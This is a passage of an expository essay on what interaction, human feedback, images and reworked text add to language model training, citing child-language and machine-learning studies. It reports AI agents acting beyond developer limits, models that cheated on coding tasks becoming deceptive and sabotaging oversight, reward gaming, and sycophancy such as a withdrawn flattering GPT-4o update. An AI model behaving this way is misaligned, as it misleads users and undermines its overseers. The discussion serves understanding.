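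We should be careful about blaming text-only training for the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Those agents began as text predictors, but they also had extensive later training, which can cause harmful behaviour by itself. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice, it became broadly misaligned. In another of their experiments, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned. To trace an incident to pretraining, investigators would need to compare the agent with its base model and the versions in between. Even that comparison might not identify the cause, because the base model may be unable to do the task.

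## Whether feedback, interaction and images supply what text lacks

Children learn their first language from people who are physically with them and usually speak for a purpose. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that the lack of such interaction in training explains several weaknesses of language models, including false statements, social biases, trouble working out what speakers imply, and the need for large amounts of text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas a person encounters an estimated 200 million by the age of 20. But Beuls and Van Eecke call this comparison "virtually meaningless" because a child in a conversation receives much more than words.

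Developers could add some of what text lacks through interaction, human feedback or images, or try to get more out of the text itself. These remedies supply different things, so one that helps a model connect the word "kettle" to kettles may not help it recognise an offer of tea.

### What children get from other people

If a mother says "duck" while she and her child are both paying attention to a rubber duck, the child has a good clue to what the word refers to. Psychologists call this shared focus joint attention. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language* reports that joint attention around a child's first birthday is associated with later language ability, but researchers disagree about why.

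*Capturing Joint Attention* (Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations. In the first, the child only needs to look at the duck while hearing the word. In the second, the child must also be aware that they and their mother are attending to the duck together, and understand that she means to name it. This is similar to the difference between two people who separately know that the kettle is hot and two people who have that fact as common ground.

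Researchers analysed videos of 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-olds and measured joint attention in two ways. One measure counted any period of at least half a second in which both looked at the same toy. The other required an exchange in which one partner drew attention to a toy, the other responded, and the first acknowledged the response. Both measures helped predict how many words the children could say at 15 months, even after the researchers allowed for how many they said at 12 months and how often their mothers named toys. The exchange measure was the better predictor.

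This supports the social explanation, but the exchanges lasted 29 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for the shared looks, and could involve touch and speech. The exchanges may just have been a better measure of how absorbed the pair were in playing. *Quantifying latent social motivation* also cites some evidence that a child's own sustained gaze at the object is especially important, which fits the simpler explanation.

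Experiments give stronger evidence that a live partner matters. Babies gradually lose the ability to distinguish speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. *The Developing Social Brain* describes a study in which Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin. A Mandarin speaker played with and read to one group, a second group watched films of the same speaker, and a third heard the speaker through headphones. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, only the babies who had met the speaker in person could distinguish the Mandarin sounds again after 12 sessions. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English through television.

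The timing of a partner's responses also matters. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds picked up sound patterns from their mothers' speech when the mothers responded to their babbling, but not when they heard recorded responses that were not timed to it.

These findings are weaker evidence about language models than they seem. The babies who failed to learn from films and headphones still heard Mandarin sounds, so they may have lacked a reason to pay attention rather than information. A language model processes every token in its training text and learns grammar without anyone talking to it. Babies can also learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing* cites studies in which they regained sensitivity to the faces of another race from videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD. But neither a recording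 nor a fixed collection of text can respond to what the learner does.

### Learning English by answering questions

Beuls and Van Eecke use two terms from the psychologist Michael Tomasello for what children do in these interactions. Intention reading is working out what someone means using the situation, and pattern finding is generalising from such cases. A child who hears "bear gone" as a toy bear disappears can guess what the whole phrase means. If the child then hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears, the child can work out what each word contributes.

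They describe an experiment in which a program learns English in a similar way, by trying to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The program starts with concepts such as colours, materials and sizes, and with basic operations such as finding the objects in a picture and counting them. It knows no English. Learning then goes as follows:

1. A tutor program asks, "How many blocks are there?" The learner can't answer, so the tutor tells it that the answer is 4.
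2. The learner searches for a series of operations that gives 4 for this picture, such as "find the objects, keep the cubes, count them". It stores this as the meaning of the whole question.
3. The tutor later asks, "How many spheres are there?" about another picture, and supplies the answer 3. The learner finds "find the objects, keep the balls, count them".
4. By comparing the two questions, the learner arrives at a general pattern, "How many Xs are there?", and at meanings for "block" and "sphere".
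5. Each pairing of words and meaning has a score. The score rises when the pairing leads to a correct answer and falls when it leads to a wrong one, and successful pairings also lower the scores of their rivals.

The learner needs the scores because a guess can fit one picture by accident. If the first picture also contained four red objects, the learner might conclude that "blocks" meant red things. A picture with five cubes and two red objects would expose the mistake. After about 25,000 questions, the learner's success rate reached about 100%.

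This shows how interaction can supply a link that text lacks. In Bender and Koller's photograph case, nothing connected the English to the pictures, but here every question comes with a picture and a correct answer. The learner can therefore acquire conventional meanings, at least for a small part of English. It learns much less about communicative intent, because the tutor always wants an answer to the question and never, for example, asks how many blocks are on the floor as a way of telling someone to tidy up. The learner also starts with the concepts and operations that the questions require, and nobody could list in advance all those that ordinary conversation requires.

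### A simulated parent

Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, studied interaction in a setting closer to a language model's. Their "child" was a transformer with 2.9 million parameters, pretrained on about 725,000 words that parents had said to infants aged up to 12 months. The "parent" was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each 25-turn conversation, Gemini received a description of a play scene and talked to the network as a parent would. Under a separate prompt, Gemini also scored the network's latest utterance from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand. The researchers used this score as the reward to train the network by reinforcement learning.

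The network's utterances became easier to understand, according to Gemini, and more like those of real children. Its grammar did not improve. In one test, the network had to prefer "There are two wugs" to "There are two wug", and make similar choices for other invented words. It got 5 of 11 right before the interaction and 4 afterwards. In another, it had to pick the odd one out of three words, such as "banana" from "mommy", "banana" and "baby". It was right 51% of the time before and 52% afterwards, where guessing would give 33%. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may contribute more to the pragmatic side of language than to its structure, as we would expect on the third view.

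The evidence for the pragmatic improvement is weak. Gemini both gave the rewards and measured the result, so the network may have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly rather than to communicate clearly. GPT-4's scores for a sample of the utterances correlated with Gemini's at only 0.57. The greater similarity to children's speech is more convincing, because Xu and colleagues also found it with a measure that didn't involve Gemini.

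Another problem is that the instructions told Gemini to give high scores to utterances that directly express a specific request, and low scores to those whose intention takes effort to work out. "I want tea" should therefore score higher than "The kettle is hot", even when Ana would understand both. Training on these scores discourages hints and doesn't reward the network for understanding them.

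Neither experiment approaches the scale of a modern language model. Beuls and Van Eecke do not claim that simulations like theirs could match large models in the near future. They also consider it infeasible to base every reward on a real interaction, because models need so much data. A simulated partner is more practical, but it can teach only what it has learned about how people respond. Reinforcement learning itself has scaled well, as results in mathematics and programming show, but in those fields an automatic checker rewards the model for a correct answer, whether or not anyone understands it.

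### Turning preferences into a reward

Learning from human preferences has also scaled, because raters can judge replies without taking part in a conversation. They compare several replies to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a number, r. The usual formula relates the numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

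Suppose someone asks whether their homemade birdhouse will keep the rain out. Reply A praises the birdhouse, and reply B points out that the roof will leak. If raters choose reply A three times out of four, the reward model should score it about 1.1 higher than reply B.

Reinforcement learning then makes replies with a high reward more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original probabilities. If this worked perfectly, the result would be:

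new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.25, praise becomes 81 times as likely as the warning. A quarter of the raters preferred the warning about the leak, but the trained model would almost never give it.

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that preference ratings are an idealised form of the communicative feedback children get in conversation, and that these ratings bring a model closer to what a community of speakers expects. A parent who nods at a child's remark, or asks what the child meant, shows whether the remark was understood, but doesn't correct its grammar. Ratings do add something new, because pretraining text contains many reactions to what people wrote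 but none to what this model has written.

As preliminary evidence, Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compared the base model GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later version with preference training. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The dog with the cats", where people often wrongly choose "are". The base model was right 97% of the time on these sentences, and the later model 28%. Across nine kinds of sentence, the later model's scores correlated with people's at 0.86, compared with −0.04 for the base model. The researchers suggest that raters may have unconsciously preferred replies containing such mistakes.

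The result suggests that a comparatively small amount of later training can override patterns learned from a vast amount of text. It is weaker evidence that ratings teach communication, because the researchers say only that preference training was "seemingly" the main difference between the models, and a model that makes the same grammatical mistakes as people is not necessarily easier to understand.

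A high rating also differs from successful communication. Ben's answer succeeds if Ana realises that she can have tea. Raters often judge a reply they didn't need, before anyone has acted on it. Beuls and Van Eecke compare the problem to measuring how busy a shop is by counting how often its door opens. The count is a good guide until the owner rewards staff for increasing it. Staff may then spend their time opening and closing the door. Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that any measure of something as complex as human communication could be entirely safe from this kind of manipulation.

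A model can raise its ratings through sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes preference training as a way of aligning a model's output with people's communicative needs, but lists sycophancy among the remaining concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those ratings came from the people talking to the model, so using their feedback instead of outside raters' does not remove the problem.

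Sycophancy is hard to train away because praise is sometimes the right response, as it was for senders in Kwon's study who wanted recognition. A thumbs-up for praise does not show whether the sender wanted recognition or would have preferred advice on keeping a birdhouse dry. The model could ask, but in Shaikh and colleagues' study, preference tuning made one model's requests for clarification less well timed.

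### What images add

A picture can show things that people seldom put into words. Beuls and Van Eecke give the example of a map, which shows the distances between many places at once. Describing all those distances in words would be very laborious.

Images also seem to bring a model's concepts closer to people's. In a comparison published in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues found that text-only models matched people's ratings of words better on features unrelated to the senses or movement, such as pleasantness, than on sensory and motor features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision. These were deployed systems that differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images as well as training two otherwise identical models would. The pattern is still plausible, because text about coffee describes how much people enjoy it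 more fully than how it smells or how they hold the cup.

A model can know what a kettle looks like without knowing why Ben mentioned one. To learn that from an image, it would need to see the situation in which he spoke, such as Ana at the door or a toddler reaching for the handle. Most captioned images on the web don't show what prompted someone to speak, because the caption usually describes the picture instead of quoting someone in it.

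Recordings of daily life come closer to what a child experiences. Beuls and Van Eecke cite a model trained on 61 hours of what one toddler saw and heard, recorded by a head-mounted camera over 19 months. They see no fundamental barrier to collecting much more data with sensors like human senses, but they say no comprehensive collection exists and creating one would raise technical, ethical and financial problems.

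Training on images also can't help a model with a situation it isn't shown during use. In Cheng and Cotterell's tests, the image-trained models received only the words and stayed below the same ceilings as the text-only models.

### Getting more out of the same text

Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, try to improve pretraining using only text. Their method, L2T, uses a program to turn ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors, counting characters, putting shuffled words or sentences back in order, removing a sentence that doesn't belong, and filling in a missing passage. The model trains on a mixture of these exercises and ordinary text, still by next-token prediction.

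The researchers trained base models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In one comparison, all the text came from the same 42 billion tokens. The ordinary models went through this text more than twice, while the L2T models received it once in its original form and again as exercises. Any advantage for L2T therefore could not come from more source text.

The researchers tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. With the same source text, L2T raised the overall score from 78.1 to 80.9 for the smaller model and from 78.9 to 81.2 for the larger one. With a larger supply of text, the gains were 1.6 and 1.8 points.

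The largest improvements, of 7 to 11 points, were on what linguists call islands, parts of a sentence that a question can't ask about. For example, English speakers can ask "What did Ben boil?" but not "What did Ana leave because Ben boiled?" L2T made little difference to scores on some other rules, including one on which the ordinary models already scored above 93. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, but the overall score rose in all four comparisons.

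When the researchers trained models on one exercise at a time, restoring missing spaces lowered scores on word forms by up to 33 points. The full mixture usually made little difference on general tests of reading, common sense and prediction, but the larger model scored 1.4 points lower on average than its ordinary version when both used the same source text. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that seeing the original text repeatedly had helped the ordinary model remember facts.

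The improvements concern the form of language, which base models already learn well. L2T cannot add information about what writers intended, because a program makes the exercises by rearranging, removing or counting parts of what they wrote. It changes what the model has to learn to reduce its loss. L2T therefore remedies a kind of learning misalignment in which the text contains a pattern but ordinary prediction does too little to make the model learn it.

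### Which gaps more text can narrow

The reversal curse and the failures on the path task are also problems of this kind, since models did better, without needing images or interaction, after changes to the order of the text or to what they had to predict.

More text can also help with things people rarely write down, if it differs in kind from ordinary web pages. Examples are transcripts of everyday conversation and the pages to which Ruan and colleagues added missing thoughts.

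To know what a user means by an isolated sentence such as "The kettle is hot", a model needs information from the occasion itself, such as earlier messages, an image of the kitchen, the speaker's voice or an answer to a question. Some of this information can be text, but more pretraining text can't replace it because the model needs it while it is being used.

A model also can't learn whether its reply worked from text written before it replied. Ratings provide some of this information, but they record only whether someone liked the reply. Developers would learn more from what happened next, such as whether the user had to rephrase the request, or whether a birdhouse built from the reply's instructions leaked.
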